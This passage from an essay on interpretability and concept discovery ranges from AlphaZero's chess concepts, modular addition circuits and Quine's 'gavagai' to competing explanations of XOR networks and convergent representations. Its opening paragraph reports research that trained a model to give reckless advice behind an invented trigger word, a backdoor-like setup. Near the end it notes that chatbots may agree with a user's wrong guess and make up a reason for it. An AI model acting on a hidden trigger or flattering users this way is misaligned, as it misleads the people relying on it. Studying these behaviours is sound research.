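Africa and Holmes also used new words to make harmful behaviour harder to trigger. When developers train a model on harmful examples under a prompt that asks for harm, the model tends to show the behaviour less without that prompt. But users can bring the behaviour back by typing the prompt. Africa and Holmes used a new word as the prompt, then removed the word before deployment. In a Qwen model trained this way on reckless sports advice, typing an English description of the behaviour produced misaligned answers 0.1% of the time, compared with 32% when the training prompt had been in English.

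They then compared the model's activations under the new word with those under about 1,040 typed prompts. In the sports and finance tests, no typed prompt produced activations close to the new word's. The word seems to put the model in a state that people can't reach by typing. This doesn't show that the model has a concept beyond human language, because the behaviour the word triggers is reckless advice, which everyone understands. The separation also came partly from the later training on harmful examples, since in two of the three models some typed prompts had been close to the new word before that training.

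### From one surprising move to a concept

Games offer a better chance of finding a concept that people lack, because machines play some of them far better than people do. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played Move 37 against the champion Lee Sedol. Its developers estimated that a person would have chosen that move only one time in 10,000. Hewitt and colleagues cite it as a likely sign of a concept that people still don't understand. But the move is only one example of that concept, and many different ideas could have led to it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) quotes the games researcher Marc Lanctot on a 2023 finding that human players have improved since the match, which suggests that people can learn from such moves even if nobody has stated the idea behind them.

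Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that connect many positions. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. An earlier study, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, had found that many human chess concepts could be predicted from its activations anyway. Schut and colleagues wanted the ones that weren't human:

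1. They collected positions on which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. Any concept that explained the stronger version's choice was likely to be advanced.
2. AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations. For each position, they saved the activations along the continuation it preferred, *z⁺*, and along a worse one, *z⁻*.
3. They looked for a vector *v*, with as few active entries as possible, such that *v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻* at every step. If the preferred plan avoided something, they reversed the inequality.
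4. They tested whether each concept was *teachable*. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of them and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
5. They tested whether each concept was *novel*, by trying to rebuild *v* from patterns in AlphaZero's activations for its own games and then for human games. They kept *v* only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction, which removed another 27.1%.

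About 17 out of 1,000 candidates would pass both filters. The researchers did not need to label concepts in advance, but they did assume that each concept corresponds to a direction in the activations.

The novelty test is weaker than its name suggests. The vectors came from AlphaZero's own games, which might give those games an advantage in the reconstruction. Schut and colleagues could check this by extracting vectors from human games and seeing whether the same test made them look uniquely human. The test also relies on human games, and players may understand an idea they seldom get to use.

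### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach the concepts to four of the world's best players: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers never named or described the concepts, so the players had to learn them from examples.

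| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| all | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Scores improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error seems too small, because eight gains, three ties and two losses totalling 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.3 across concepts. The gain is still unlikely to be pure chance, but Schut and colleagues rightly call the study a proof of concept.

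It is less clear what the grandmasters learned. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have encouraged the players to look for counterintuitive moves in general. When teaching the earlier version of AlphaZero, the researchers ruled out a similar explanation by also training it on random positions, which helped much less. The human study had no such comparison, though the researchers could have shown some players solutions for one concept and tested them on another.

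For example, in one puzzle the grandmaster suggested moving White's bishop straight to e3, a good square. AlphaZero moves it to g5 first, which provokes Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreats to e3. The pawn's advance weakens the defence of Black's king. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position, a sacrifice that would lose if the pawn hadn't moved.

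Chess players already know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens. The grandmaster missed the combination but followed it after seeing the solution. The grandmaster's score on puzzles for this concept rose from zero out of four to two out of four. In a second puzzle for the same concept, White prepares to advance a pawn that shelters its own king. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious what the two puzzles have in common. They suggest that the concept involves using an opponent's weaknesses for long-term goals, but this could describe a lot of good chess.

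They also point out that any description in existing words will make a new concept sound like old ones. So the familiar description doesn't rule out that people lacked the concept, but it isn't evidence that they did. It would be better evidence if a player could look at new positions and reliably tell which ones were examples of the concept. The grandmasters only had to find the best move, which they might do for other reasons.

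Sometimes a model uses considerations that people know but gives them different priority. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, describes a concept about gaining space on the board while behind in material. One grandmaster solved a puzzle of this kind before the lesson but missed a later one, rejecting AlphaZero's move because Black could try to keep the extra material. Chess players understand both space and material, but AlphaZero weighs them differently.

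### Later attempts to describe what chess programs know

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, make a stronger claim about another chess network. They trained probes to detect six human concepts, such as control of the centre. The probes were roughly 70–85% accurate in early layers but typically only 50–65% accurate in a late one, and they conclude that the network's representations become "alien". But a failed probe does not show what the network represents instead. The late layers may discard details of the position that no longer help to choose a move.

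Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, asked language models to explain why Stockfish, the strongest chess program, prefers one move to another. Each explanation had to be a small program that returned "true" for positions reached through the better move and "false" for others. The models often picked out irrelevant details, such as a black pawn on a particular square. Explanations from Anthropic's Fable 5 scored only 3.1% on new positions, as measured by the lowest accuracy across three kinds of position.

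Press and Golubev then had the models propose general patterns and kept those that appeared more often in 100,000 winning positions than in 100,000 losing ones. Choosing explanations from these patterns raised Fable 5's score to 29.6%. Fifteen titled players preferred the new explanations to the old ones 60% of the time, but the margin of error included 50%.

Most of the 192 patterns use familiar ideas, such as having more material, but a few are odd. One, from Anthropic's Opus 5, compares the share of each side's legal moves that risk losing the piece that moves, and applies if the opponent's share is at least 12 percentage points higher. Chess has no standard name for this idea, but a player could understand it from one sentence. Press and Golubev don't claim that Stockfish itself uses any of these patterns.

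### Adding numbers on a circle

In an older case, from 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed a network that had learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. The network was small enough for them to work out its method from its weights. It placed the numbers on circles and added their angles, whereas a person would add the numbers and subtract 113 if the total was too large.

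A clock does the same with 12 hours. Eight o'clock is at 240 degrees and seven hours is a turn of 210 degrees. Together they make 450 degrees, which is one full turn plus 90, so the hand points to three.

The network represents a number *a* by cos(2π*ka*/113) and sin(2π*ka*/113), for a handful of whole numbers *k*. It combines two numbers using identities from school trigonometry, such as:

*cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y*

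It then scores each possible answer *c* by adding up cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113) over its values of *k*. For the right answer, every angle is a whole number of turns, so every cosine is 1. With *k* = 1 alone, an answer that was off by one would score 0.998, almost as much as the right one. With *k* = 41, the same wrong answer would score −0.65, so using several circles helps. The network's performance collapsed when the researchers removed the parts of the calculation at the values of *k* it uses, but not when they removed other values.

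This method groups numbers in ways that nobody would think to look for. With *k* = 41, 11 steps go almost exactly four times round the circle, so the network places 0, 11, 22 and 33 next to one another, while 1 is more than a third of a turn from 0. People have no name for this kind of similarity, but they have known the mathematics behind it for centuries, and only its use for simple addition is unfamiliar.

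Nanda and colleagues could recognise the method because they already knew trigonometry. If the network had used mathematics that nobody had worked out, they might have had its weights but no description that fitted them. The result would have looked much the same if the network had used a familiar method and they had failed to identify it.

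## Is there a fact about which categories a model has?

Nanda and colleagues tested their trigonometric description against the network's weights and found that it fitted. But more than one description can pass every test. If two incompatible descriptions of a model's categories fitted all the possible evidence, there might be no fact about which was right. Philosophers have argued over a similar claim about languages since 1960, when W. V. Quine's *Word and Object* described a linguist trying to translate a word that a speaker of an unknown language uses when a rabbit appears.

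### Rabbits and rabbit parts

The linguist doesn't know a word of the speaker's language and has no interpreter. A rabbit runs past, the speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". Quine argued that nothing makes this translation correct. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* sets out the argument at length. In outline:

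1. The linguist has only the speaker's behaviour to go on, above all which sentences the speaker accepts or rejects in which situations.
2. Wherever there is a rabbit, there is also an undetached part of a rabbit, such as its ear, and a brief stage in a rabbit's life. A speaker whose word meant any of these would answer "yes" to "Gavagai?" in exactly the same situations.
3. Further questions don't help. The linguist might point to the ear, then to the foot, and ask, "Is this the same gavagai as that?" A "yes" seems to rule out rabbit parts, because an ear is not a foot. But the words that the linguist took for "is the same as" could mean "is part of the same rabbit as", and then "yes" is also the right answer for rabbit parts.
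4. Physical facts have to settle any real question. They settle the temperature of a gas, for example, because it depends on how fast the molecules move. For meaning, the relevant physical facts are about how speakers behave or would behave.
5. Those facts fit several incompatible translations, so there is no fact about which is right.

Steps 1 to 3 show at most that the linguist can't find out what "gavagai" refers to. Step 4 moves from this to the claim that there is no fact about what it refers to.

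Quine didn't think this made translation impossible. A practical linguist will choose "rabbit", but *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013) quotes Quine as saying that an "implicit maxim" guides the choice, and explains that he saw no objective basis for it. The maxim is roughly that a short word probably names a whole thing that stands out from its background and moves as one. Quine thought linguists bring this maxim with them rather than learn it from the speaker.

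### Replies to Quine

Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor tried to improve on the question about the ear and the foot. One way is to combine words. Suppose a brown rabbit with a white tail runs past. If "gavagai" means "rabbit part", the speaker should accept "white gavagai", since the white tail is visible. If the speaker rejects it, "rabbit" looks like the better translation. Christopher Hookway defended Quine by arguing that a translator can always adjust something else, however odd the result. Here, the translator could render the word for "white" as "part of a white animal".

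David Lewis thought that oddness does count against a translation. He held that some groupings are more natural than others, and that a word refers to the most natural candidate that fits its use. Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue" applies to green things until some future date and to blue things afterwards. Everything anyone has said so far about green emeralds fits "grue" equally well, but Lewis would say that "green" means green, because green things form a more natural group than grue things. This is hard to apply to a model, because a grouping may be natural for the network but look bizarre to people, like the circles on which Nanda and colleagues' network placed numbers.

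A learner's biases provide a more testable standard. Psychologists have found that young children who hear a new word while looking at an unfamiliar object usually take the word to name the whole object. If speakers of every language learn this way, "rabbit" is a better translation because of a fact about the speakers, not only because it suits the linguist.

Human languages also use few of the categories open to them. Boster's *Categories and Cognitive Anthropology* describes a survey of words for siblings in 245 societies. A language can distinguish eight kinds of sibling, according to the sex of the person, the sex of the sibling and which of them is older. There are 4,140 ways to group these eight kinds, but only 12 occurred regularly in the survey. So a linguist can reasonably expect an unfamiliar language to resemble other human languages, though not English in particular, since only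 about 10% of the societies sort siblings by the sibling's sex alone, as *brother* and *sister* do.

Models may not share these biases. For a 2019 paper, Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed people and image classifiers pictures such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. People went by the shape and answered "cat", while classifiers trained on ordinary photographs tended to go by the texture and answer "elephant". Some later and larger models rely much more on shape. Researchers can therefore measure a model's bias, but they have to test the model itself and can't infer the bias from children.

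Noam Chomsky objected more generally that evidence never singles out one theory of anything, yet nobody concludes from this that there are no facts about tables and trees. Quine replied that translation has a further problem, because even after physicists have settled on a theory of what the world contains, a translator who accepts that theory in full can still choose between translations.

This reply works only if Quine has counted all the relevant facts. Dolan (1967) argued that Quine's criteria for judging translations leave out much of the evidence, so indeterminacy does not follow from them. Other philosophers object that if Quine is right, English speakers can't know whether they themselves mean rabbits or rabbit parts, which is hard to believe. That argument is less useful for models, since Song and colleagues found no evidence that models have special access to their own knowledge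 of language.

### "God's truth" and "hocus-pocus"

Linguists had a version of this argument before Quine's book appeared. In a 1952 review of Zellig Harris's *Methods in Structural Linguistics*, Fred Householder described two extreme positions. "God's truth" linguists believe a language has a structure and that their job is to find it. "Hocus-pocus" linguists believe they have a formless mass of data and that their job is to impose some order that doesn't conflict with it.

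A linguist could, for instance, analyze the start of English *chip* as a single consonant or as a *t* followed by the *sh* of *ship*, and could write down every English word using either analysis. A God's truth linguist would ask which is correct, and a hocus-pocus linguist would ask which is more convenient. Harris saw no need to treat different tools of analysis as competing.

Anthropologists met this problem when they analysed words for relatives. *Componential analysis* looks for distinctions that separate every term in a set from every other. Generation and sex are enough to separate *father*, *mother*, *son* and *daughter*. But another distinction groups *father* with *daughter* and *mother* with *son*. Combined with either generation or sex, it separates the four terms equally well.

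In 1964, Burling observed that some anthropologists had noticed such alternatives, but none seemed to have considered how many there were. Four terms can be split in two in seven ways, and 96 different sets of these splits distinguish all four terms. Eight terms can be split in 127 ways, which gives far too many sets to list. Burling concluded that componential analyses have real but limited value.

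New evidence can narrow the choice between analyses that fit the same data. Boster compares two analyses of English kinship terms that both assign every relative to the right term. Anthony Wallace and John Atkins placed the terms on a scale of generations, with grandfathers two steps up and grandsons two steps down. Kimball Romney and Roy D'Andrade instead treated *grandfather* and *grandson* as alike, because each is the reverse of the other and both are two generations away. Romney and D'Andrade asked 116 high-school students which of three terms was most different from the other two. Their analysis predicts that students would pick *father* from *grandfather*, *father* and *grandson*, and the students' choices supported it.

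But Boster reports that when the question is about *my grandfather*, *my father* and *my grandson*, most people pick *my grandson*, as the rival analysis predicts. According to Boster, "my" makes people think of particular men instead of relationships, and two older men are more alike than either is like a boy. Both groupings seem to be real, and the wording determines which one people use. A researcher who asks for "the" grouping of these terms, in people or in a model, has therefore not fully specified the question.

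### Newmeyer against Haspelmath

Haspelmath's separation of descriptive categories from comparative concepts implies that languages don't draw on a common stock of grammatical categories. In *Pre-established categories don't exist* (2007), he argues that linguists describing a language and children learning it have to posit its categories afresh. Choosing from a ready-made list would be easier, but the lists that linguists have proposed still rely heavily on Latin and English grammar. Haspelmath later called this position "categorial particularism" in a mailing-list message, *typology and categorial particularism* (2008).

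Frederick Newmeyer replied in the same journal issue as Haspelmath (2007), which summarises the reply as a defence of universal formal categories, meaning grammatical classes such as "noun" that hold across languages. Newmeyer's opponents, including William Croft and Matthew Dryer, think that comparing languages requires only shared meanings and each language's own categories. Newmeyer answers that many generalisations linguists want to make, such as those about word order, concern grammatical classes and not just meanings. He replied again in *On comparative concepts and descriptive categories* (2010), after Haspelmath had set out comparative concepts in full.

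Part of this disagreement can be tested. If you know that a drink is real tea, you can expect it to contain caffeine, even though you didn't use caffeine to identify it. Haspelmath denies that categories matched across languages support this kind of inference, because each language has its own history. If matched categories regularly shared properties outside the definition used to match them, that would favour Newmeyer. To run the same test on models, researchers could match a feature in one model to a feature in another by the texts that activate them, then check whether steering with each has similar effects.

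Lander and Arkadiev (2016) doubt that the two kinds of category are as distinct as some linguists would like. They also think that a description that starts with no prior categories is more an illusion than a reality, and not even desirable. The same seems true of describing models, even when researchers search without labels.

### What the inside of a network can settle

Quine's linguist could observe only behaviour, but someone studying an open model can read every weight and activation. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, compare the move to studying model internals with the change in psychology around 1960, when researchers stopped explaining people purely by stimulus and response and began to study mental representations. Access to the internals appears to remove the first step of Quine's argument, that behaviour is the only evidence available.

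Davies and Khakzar note that, without some interpretation, a researcher can say only that the activations are the representations and that the network's calculation is its algorithm. Lewis similarly imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a person called Karl. He thought that these facts would rule out radically different accounts of Karl's beliefs, provided that the interpreter respected certain principles, such as treating Karl as rational. But in his earlier work he accepted that the physical facts might not determine whether a word applied to rabbits or to brief stages of rabbits.

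Quine also considered the possibility that whatever links a sentence to its translation is somewhere in a bilingual person's nerves. Another bilingual could have different links and translate differently, yet speak each language in just the same way. The verbalisers that began from ordinary summaries and from false ones came fairly close to this, since their English texts conflicted but led to almost equally good reconstructions.

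Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested directly whether internal evidence singles out one explanation. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There is more than one way to do this:

- "at least one input is 1, but not both"
- "the first is 1 and the second isn't, or the second is 1 and the first isn't"

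These use different intermediate categories, so the researchers asked which ones the network had. The network was small enough for them to search exhaustively in two ways.

In one search, they looked for *circuits*, parts of the network that still compute XOR when everything else has been deleted. They found 85 that made no errors. They then interpreted each neuron in a circuit as a logical operation, by choosing cut-offs that turned its activations into 0s and 1s. There was usually more than one way to do this. Here is an invented neuron that simply adds its inputs:

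| Inputs | Activation | With a cut-off at 0.5 | With a cut-off at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| **Interpretation** | | "at least one" | "both" |

On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations, which makes 45,543 in total.

In the other search, they started with two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that matched each algorithm's intermediate steps. Neurons counted as a match only if changing them affected the output exactly as changing the step would. Both algorithms matched perfectly, and together they could be placed in the network in 159 different ways.

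As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four tasks.

### How much of this is the method's doing?

Some of these explanations exist because the criteria are loose. A circuit may still compute XOR after the rest of the network is deleted, but that doesn't show that the intact network relies on it. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria that would require an explanation to account for every part of the network or give a causal reason for leaving it out. They doubt that a preference for simplicity would be enough, since it seems arbitrary to reject an entirely different explanation because it uses one more neuron.

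Allowing only 0s and 1s also helps create the two rival interpretations. The invented neuron computes a count, and someone who could describe it that way would not need a cut-off to turn it into "at least one" or "both". In this respect the two interpretations resemble the nominative and accusative of *John*, where a foreign scheme creates a choice that the system doesn't contain. However, a richer vocabulary would not eliminate every rival interpretation, and it might introduce new ones.

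Méloux and colleagues also consider no longer requiring a single explanation. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world in different terms and make identical predictions. An explanation of a network might likewise be good enough if it lets people predict and control the network. Some researchers gave this answer when critics objected that trained swaps can work through dormant pathways. The answer is reasonable for a monitor, but it leaves unanswered whether the category belongs to the model.

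Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, are closer to the God's truth position. They argue that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, so how faithfully an explanation fits a model is well defined. They admit that the field's success depends on a further conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. But even a well-defined measure of fit can produce a tie, as it did 45,543 times in the XOR network.

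It is hard to know how far the result extends to language models. In these experiments, the number of explanations rose with the size of the network and fell with the number of tasks it performed, and language models are much larger and perform far more tasks. An XOR network also has only four basic inputs, so a wrong description has few chances to fail. Rival labels for a language model's features usually differ on some input, so a researcher can find out which is better. For example, "agents" and "things that can want something" might differ over a ghost, and "long words" and "rare words" differ over *lynx*, which is short but rare.

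Other choices, such as which axes to use for a region of activations, may have no right answer until the researcher says what the description is for. Whether a group of animals is one category or five may depend on how much detail matters. There can still be a definite fact about whether the model treats two inputs alike at a given layer, by a given measure and to a given tolerance. If two labels agree about every possible input and intervention, as "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" were meant to agree about every situation, a safety researcher loses nothing by leaving open which label is correct.

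### Do different learners find the same categories?

We would have less to worry about if the world pushed all capable learners towards the same categories. The alignment researcher John Wentworth calls this idea the *natural abstraction hypothesis*. A gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but a few quantities, such as temperature and pressure, summarize almost everything about them that matters at a distance. Finding those quantities would help any learner predict the gas.

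Wentworth and David Lorell published a mathematical version in 2025. They call a hidden variable a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions. A coin's bias, for example, meets both. Once you know the bias, earlier flips don't help you predict later ones, and you can estimate it well from 1,000 flips even if any one of them is missing. They proved that if two learners make the same predictions, and each learner's hidden variables explain the connections between the observations, then you can work out one learner's natural latents from the other's hidden variables. They also showed that, without further assumptions, no weaker conditions guarantee this. Two learners could therefore agree in all their predictions and still have no dependable translation between categories that don't meet the conditions.

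Boster's account of folk classification suggests where the conditions roughly hold. Animal species differ in many features at once, so a bird's beak, song and plumage help predict one another. Soil texture varies gradually and largely independently of colour, so there are no obvious places to divide soils. The K'ekchi' Maya farmers Boster worked with sorted soils mainly into good and bad, according to whether maize would grow. We should expect different learners to agree about which birds are robins, but to agree about which soils are good only if they want to grow the same crop.

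Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a similar idea about trained networks in 2024. Their *Platonic representation hypothesis* is that as models improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. Huh and colleagues compared vision models with language models using about 1,000 pictures and their captions. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision model placed closest to it, did the same for its caption in a language model, and counted how many picture-caption pairs appeared in both lists. The lists overlapped more for better language models. Huh and colleagues suggest that representations converge partly because fewer of them can serve many tasks than can serve one. This fits Méloux and colleagues' finding that the number of explanations fell as they added tasks.

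The highest overlap was only about 0.16 out of 1, though chance would produce only about 0.01. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that this score could mean either strong agreement obscured by noise or large remaining differences. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that larger networks get higher similarity scores partly for statistical reasons. Correcting for this removed most of the apparent convergence in overall structure, but agreement about which items are close neighbours remained.

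If two models give items similar neighbours, that is only weak evidence that they share category boundaries. Both may place a picture of a dog near other dogs but draw the boundary of "dog" in different places, much as languages agree more about the centres of colours than about their edges. Sharing a space doesn't guarantee sharing categories either, since autoencoders trained with different seeds divided the same space differently. The models in these comparisons also learned from pictures and text made by people, so they may be converging on how people record the world. That would make them easier for us to understand, but it wouldn't show that every intelligent learner must have our categories.

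### How a model differs from a speaker

A researcher can put each question to a fresh copy of a model, so earlier questions don't affect the answer. This makes controlled contrasts much cleaner than they are with a person, who can't forget hearing about *grandfather* before hearing about *my grandfather*. The researcher can also collect free descriptions from one copy and put pointed questions to another, so the two methods don't conflict. However, copies of the same model count as only one speaker. Fieldworkers compare several people to separate the language from one person's habits. The nearest equivalent is to compare models from separate training runs, which costs far more than running one model again.

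Researchers can also alter a model and observe the effects, whereas a linguist cannot erase the category "subject" from a speaker's mind to see what still works. Interventions therefore provide evidence that fieldwork cannot, but an altered model may behave in ways that reveal little about the original.

A model trained on human text is a convenient informant because it can follow instructions in English from the start. But that training makes the monolingual method hard to imitate. A fieldworker can put English aside and work in Phola, whereas a researcher studying a language model has no second language free of human categories, only the model's activations. The training also weakens any argument from agreement. Linguists can treat two unrelated languages that share a category as roughly independent evidence, but two models trained on much of the same text are not independent, and a model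 may simply reproduce a published survey.

A chatbot's tendency to agree with its user most undermines the method of proposing a guess and waiting to be corrected. The Phola speaker who corrected González Pérez had no reason to accept his version, but a chatbot that has learned to agree may accept a wrong grouping and then make up a reason for it.

Daily life is the hardest thing to replace. Quine's linguist and speaker at least see the same rabbit, but a researcher can't point at anything for a model that takes only text, because every stimulus is already a description. The researcher also can't live among speakers, as Bloomfield tried to do. Thomas mentions that in 1940 Bloomfield and Voegelin wrote each other letters in Ojibwa, which neither had grown up speaking. The nearest substitute may be to read logs of a model doing ordinary work for other people. The researcher can notice distinctions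 in them that nobody thought to ask about, as Everett did when he overheard "turn upriver", but sees only what the model and its users wrote down.
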